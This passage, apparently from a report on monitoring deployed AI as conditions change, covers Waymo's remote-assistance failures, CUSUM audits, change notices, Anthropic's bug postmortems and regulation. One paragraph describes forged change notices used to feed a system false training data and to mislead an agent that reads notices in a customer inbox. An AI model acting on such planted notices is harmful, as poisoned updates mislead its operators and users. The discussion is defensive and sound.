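Asking about randomly chosen patients can reveal the change if the system compares each answer with its own prediction. Suppose the answers and predictions used to differ in 2% of cases and now differ in 10%. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM that averages 10,000 answers between false alarms would need about 110 answers to detect this. If the system asks about one patient in a hundred, it would see about 11,000 patients before detecting the change. The method works only if the person answering has heard of the virus.

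People also make mistakes about what is in front of them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

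The car had stopped correctly, and the human answer made it less safe. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' letters, says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that the software ignores dangerous advice. The report also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, but that practice cannot explain this error.

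One safeguard is to treat the agent's answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 90% and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives a 16% chance that the signals are active. That risk is too high when waiting takes only a minute, so the software should ask a second agent before driving on. A second "No" would lower the chance to 0.4%, but only if the two agents' errors were independent. Two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

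Attention also fails in more predictable ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. A design like Motional's, in which the agent approves a proposed plan, could encourage it. If the plan is right 99 times in 100, an agent who approves everything is 99% accurate but will never report that something has changed. A company could test for this by mixing in questions whose right answer is no. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many needless ones. The nurses in the sepsis example complained about too many alarms.

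Companies take some precautions. May Mobility told Markey in a letter that its agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and that it reviews past sessions and turns the badly handled ones into training exercises. These measures help on ordinary days, when questions arrive at a manageable rate.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark.

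Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes also sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

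In its filing, Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an agent got to them. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Waymo does not explain why the surge came hours after the first lights failed.

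Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to move it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's records, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), list 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The worst period was from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way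 to a fire. SFMTA believes the records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected the outage had cut the cars' mobile connection to the agents. Waymo later blamed the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Stopping to ask is a sensible rule for one uncertain car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars followed it in the same streets at the same time.

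### A thousand cars with the same question

In an invented example, a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 100 requests an hour, and its staff can answer 600. If the requests are independent, chance alone will rarely produce more than 130 in an hour, so the staff seem to have ample capacity. Then the power fails, and each moving car sends a request every ten minutes. The whole fleet now sends 6,000 an hour, ten times what the staff can answer.

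A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows quickly at first and then levels off. After t hours, the number of cars waiting is

900 × (1 − e^(−6t)).

| Minutes after the power fails | Cars waiting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 |
| 5 | 354 |
| 10 | 569 |
| 30 | 855 |
| Eventually | 900 |

Eventually only 100 cars are moving at any time, because 100 moving cars send exactly the 600 requests an hour that the staff can answer. Each stopped car waits an hour and a half. The transmission delays raised as a concern in the Senate report average between about 100 and 300 milliseconds each way, which is trivial compared with this wait.

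Doubling the staff or halving the number of questions would still leave 800 cars waiting. To prevent a lasting queue, the company would need ten times the staff or a tenth of the questions.

A change of regime makes many situations unfamiliar at once, so the system asks many questions in a short time, just when the answers matter most. The theory of asking for help doesn't account for this surge. It assumes a mentor who answers immediately, and its bounds limit the total number of questions over a long period, not how many arrive in the same hour.

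The order of the answers also matters. Smith saw that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. A system that treats every car separately could not identify those cars.

### The surge as an alarm

A sudden rise in requests for human answers is evidence that the regime has changed. In the invented fleet, normal traffic produces fewer than two requests a minute. If requests were independent, an alarm triggered by more than ten in one minute would give a false alarm about once every 15 months. After the power failure, it would go off within the first minute, with fewer than 90 cars waiting. Real requests cluster around roadworks and crowds, so a real threshold would have to be higher, and a CUSUM of the counts would better detect a slower rise.

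The questions also help isolate the cause. If hundreds of cars in one district send questions about dark signals, the likely cause is a power cut, not hundreds of faulty cameras. One person can then confirm the outage for the whole fleet instead of answering the same question thousands of times.

According to Waymo's filing, a sudden increase in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. But a mistake in a shared answer reaches every car. The mark also has to come off when the power returns, or it will mislead the cars as an outdated written rule would mislead an agent.

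Waymo argues in its letter to Markey, perhaps rightly, that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software performs, since the software resolves most of them itself. Its new alert still relies on a change in this kind of number. Outsiders cannot watch for a surge because all seven companies that Markey asked refused to reveal how often their cars receive human help, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports.

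Staffing figures also remain only partly public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The county's transport authority describes a city hearing in March 2026 at which Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, or to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

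Waymo's cars were part of another traffic jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie that cites reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency services had not worked as designed. Lurie also wrote that California's rules do not adequately cover how driverless cars operate during major incidents. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress, proposed federal standards later that month to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

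It is unclear whether a backlog of questions contributed to the July jam. An alert that counts only questions about dark traffic lights could miss a holiday crowd, because the lights stay on. Counting every long stop would catch more kinds of trouble but give staff less idea of the cause.

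## Announced changes, audits and reporting rules

People in San Francisco knew the date of the 4 July fireworks in advance, but a robotaxi can use that date only if somebody enters it into the software. Organisations also often know about changes in advance. A hospital's managers know that a new scanner is coming, or that a merger will bring in new patients, well before the data can show any effect, and they can tell whoever runs the monitor. They can also check a random sample of the system's results and collect complaints from its users without waiting for a prompt from the system.

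### Announcing a change

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, propose that hospitals divide this work between a committee that governs clinical AI and the clinicians who use it. The table gives some of their examples.

| What changes | Example | Committee's task | Clinicians' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | An update to the records software redefines a model's inputs | Have IT staff announce every change that could reach a model | Report new forms and templates that IT may miss |
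| Patients and setting | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Track who the patients are | Report unfamiliar groups, such as visitors from abroad |
| Behaviour | Payment rules favour a diagnosis of sepsis, so doctors record it more often | Ask staff about coming changes in how they code diagnoses | Report models that depend on those codes |

A monitor can use a notice as Shiryaev's method uses a guess about the change point, by starting from a higher probability of a change. Take the clinic whose software recalls 6.3% of women in the old regime and 10.9% in the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a change comes on one day in 1,000 and that staff announce 90% of them. A mistaken notice also arrives on one in 1,000 of the other days. When a notice arrives, the odds of a real change that day are

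(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9 to 1.

If the clinic wants odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a change before it acts, it needs data from about ln(20 / starting odds) / 0.015 women, because each woman seen after the change raises the natural log of the odds by 0.015 on average. For simplicity, the table covers only a change on that day.

| Situation | Starting odds | Women needed |
|---|---|---|
| A notice arrives | 0.9 to 1 | 210 |
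| The clinic has no system of notices | 1 to 1,000 | 660 |
| The clinic has one, but no notice arrives | 1 to 10,000 | 810 |

The notice cuts the wait by about two-thirds. As the last row shows, however, the monitor takes longer to detect an unannounced change when staff usually announce changes, because the absence of a notice is then evidence that nothing has changed. A designer who assumed that staff announce every change would set the initial probability of a change to zero on days without a notice, and no data could then raise it.

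A mistaken notice does limited harm if the clinic still waits for the data. If nothing has changed, the evidence has at most a 4.5% chance of ever reaching the required level, by Ville's inequality. Usually the evidence comes to favor no change, and after about 230 women the odds are 20 to 1 against a change.

Forged notices are more dangerous because the forger can choose the moment and may control some of the data. An attacker could announce a new regime and then feed the system false training examples, or announce a harmless update just before an attack so that staff blame the update for the alarm. A notice should therefore trigger a check, such as a larger sample of labelled cases, but should not by itself permit the system to learn. The operator also has to verify who sent it. If forgeries made false notices ten times as common, the odds of a real change after a notice would fall from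 0.9 to 0.09. A language-model agent that reads notices in the same inbox as its customers' messages is especially exposed, since any customer can write one.

### The sepsis model in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital had plenty of warning that its patients were about to change. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, report that the committee withdrew Epic Systems' sepsis model because of spurious alerts. They attribute the alerts to a new mix of patients and a change in what a fever indicated.

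They are more confident about the cause than the later study of 24 hospitals, which did not settle on one. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives that study's main finding, which is that alerts jumped even though the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients.

The committee acted only after nurses complained, weeks after the hospital learned of its first COVID-19 admission. If the committee had treated that admission as notice of a possible change, it could have started checking a random sample of alerts then, and might have learned whether the alerts were wrong or only too many. By April, a model that retrained itself every night would have trained on weeks of data from the new regime without anyone deciding whether those data were fit to learn from.

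### What a random audit costs

Notices cover only changes that somebody knows about and thinks worth announcing. A random audit can catch the others. Every day, staff determine the correct answer for a random sample of cases, and a CUSUM chart tracks the system's errors.

Suppose the normal error rate is 5%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 8% with about one false alarm a year. At 50 labelled cases a day, the average run length has to be 50 × 365 = 18,250 labels. The evidence per label after the change is

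D = 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.0081,

and Lorden's formula gives a delay of ln(18,250)/0.0081, or roughly 1,200 labels. That takes 24 days. The table repeats the calculation for other rises and for a larger audit, still with one false alarm a year.

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Labels at 50 a day | Days at 50 a day | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9,900 | 198 | 56 |
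| 8% | 1,200 | 24 | 7 |
| 15% | 140 | 3 | 1 |

Lorden's formula sets a higher threshold than necessary for small shifts. The threshold behind the 24-day figure, ln(18,250) or 9.8, would give less than one false alarm a century. By an approximation like Siegmund's, a threshold a little under 5 would give one false alarm a year and detect the rise to 8% after about 480 labels, or ten days.

But the lower threshold needs an accurate baseline. An estimate from 2,000 labelled cases typically misses the true error rate by half a percentage point. If the normal rate were really 5.5%, the lower threshold would give about three false alarms a year, while the higher one would give fewer than one every eight years. An operator who is unsure of the baseline should probably plan for closer to 24 days than ten.

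If each label takes a clinician three minutes, 50 labels a day take two and a half hours. The delay may be a bigger problem than the labour, because a system that handles 5,000 cases a day would make about 3,600 extra errors in 24 days at the higher error rate. Labels can also arrive late, since a missed cancer may go undiscovered for years.

A system that keeps learning can change many times in 24 days. Cursor's coding model, with a new version every five hours, would go through about 115 versions. An audit of this size can't approve each update before release, but the operator can use it to decide when to freeze learning and return to an older version. Notices help by showing when labels are most useful. For example, a hospital could label 50 cases a day in ordinary weeks and 200 a day after it installs a new scanner.

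### When users notice first

Users see far more of a system's answers than any audit covers, but their reports can be hard to use, as Anthropic found when three bugs degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 25 and 26 August, engineers introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes excluded the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance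 Issues* (2025).

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routing change. Anthropic had a record of the change and the user reports but no clear way to connect them, and its staff did not at first see the link. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes.

Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations missed the problem because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get repeated bad responses while another saw nothing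 unusual.

The number of complaints was probably a poor guide at first. Suppose, with invented figures, that users complain about one good answer in 1,000 and one bad answer in 100, and that the company gives a million answers a day. If 0.8% of answers are bad, complaints rise from 1,000 to about 1,070 a day, which ordinary variation could explain. If 16% are bad, complaints reach about 2,440. A monitor that also had the dates of recent changes could give more weight to the smaller rise, if engineers logged routine changes as well as the ones they thought risky. Engineers exposed one of the August bugs by removing an old workaround they believed was no longer necessary.

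Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. About six months later, users again found the faults first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. The first shortened the model's default reasoning. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. The third told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

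All three changes affected the software around the model, and Anthropic's API was unaffected. Sending a fixed set of test prompts through the API would therefore not have revealed the problems. Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending specific, reproducible examples.

Users can report only the faults they recognise. They will notice Chinese characters in an English answer, but a risk score that is slightly too low looks like any other score. Angry users can also coordinate their complaints, and some of them will be mistaken. User reports are a good reason to investigate, but a system that updated on them directly would be learning from another unreliable source.

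### What the rules require

Regulators have written rules for AI that changes after release, but many concern changes to the system rather than to the world around it.

In the United States, makers of medical devices often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change a product. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve certain changes in advance, so the maker can release each covered update without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier version listed the three parts of a plan: the intended changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined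 change control plan*). The guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

Unlike most rules, such a plan applies before the system adapts. It defines which updates the maker may release, but an approved kind of update can still rest on bad data. A model retrained on a failed sensor's readings might even pass its validation test if the test cases came from the same sensor. The maker could close this gap by adding to the plan a ban on releasing updates while an alarm is unexplained and a requirement to validate on recent, independently labelled cases.

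The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Here too, the test is whether the provider planned the change, so a change can be exempt even when it is the wrong response to a broken data feed.

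Article 72 is more relevant to the problem of a changing world. Standard Intelligence, a compliance guide, summarises it as a duty to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act leaves providers considerable freedom in designing this monitoring. A daily audit that halts learning after an alarm could meet the duty, but a slower analysis would only record what went wrong. Providers must also report serious incidents, but those reports come after the harm.

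Most of these rules have little force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are mostly on hold, so it probably binds few providers in late 2026. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

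Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old model alone even when the conditions it operates in have changed. The regulation's preamble explains the exemption in terms of further units of an unchanged design, a rationale that fits machines better than models retrained every week.

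The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far described the difficulties of monitoring without setting requirements, even for sending warnings or keeping records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants wanted trusted standards and said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do after finding an anomaly. NIST's work could improve later rules.

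Rao and colleagues also found that companies share too little information with each other. A simple notice could help most here, because the people who know about a change often work for a different company from the people who run the monitor. When a vendor updated the AI scribe in San Francisco without disclosing the details, Zhou and colleagues had to work out from clinicians' edits what the vendor could have explained in a paragraph.
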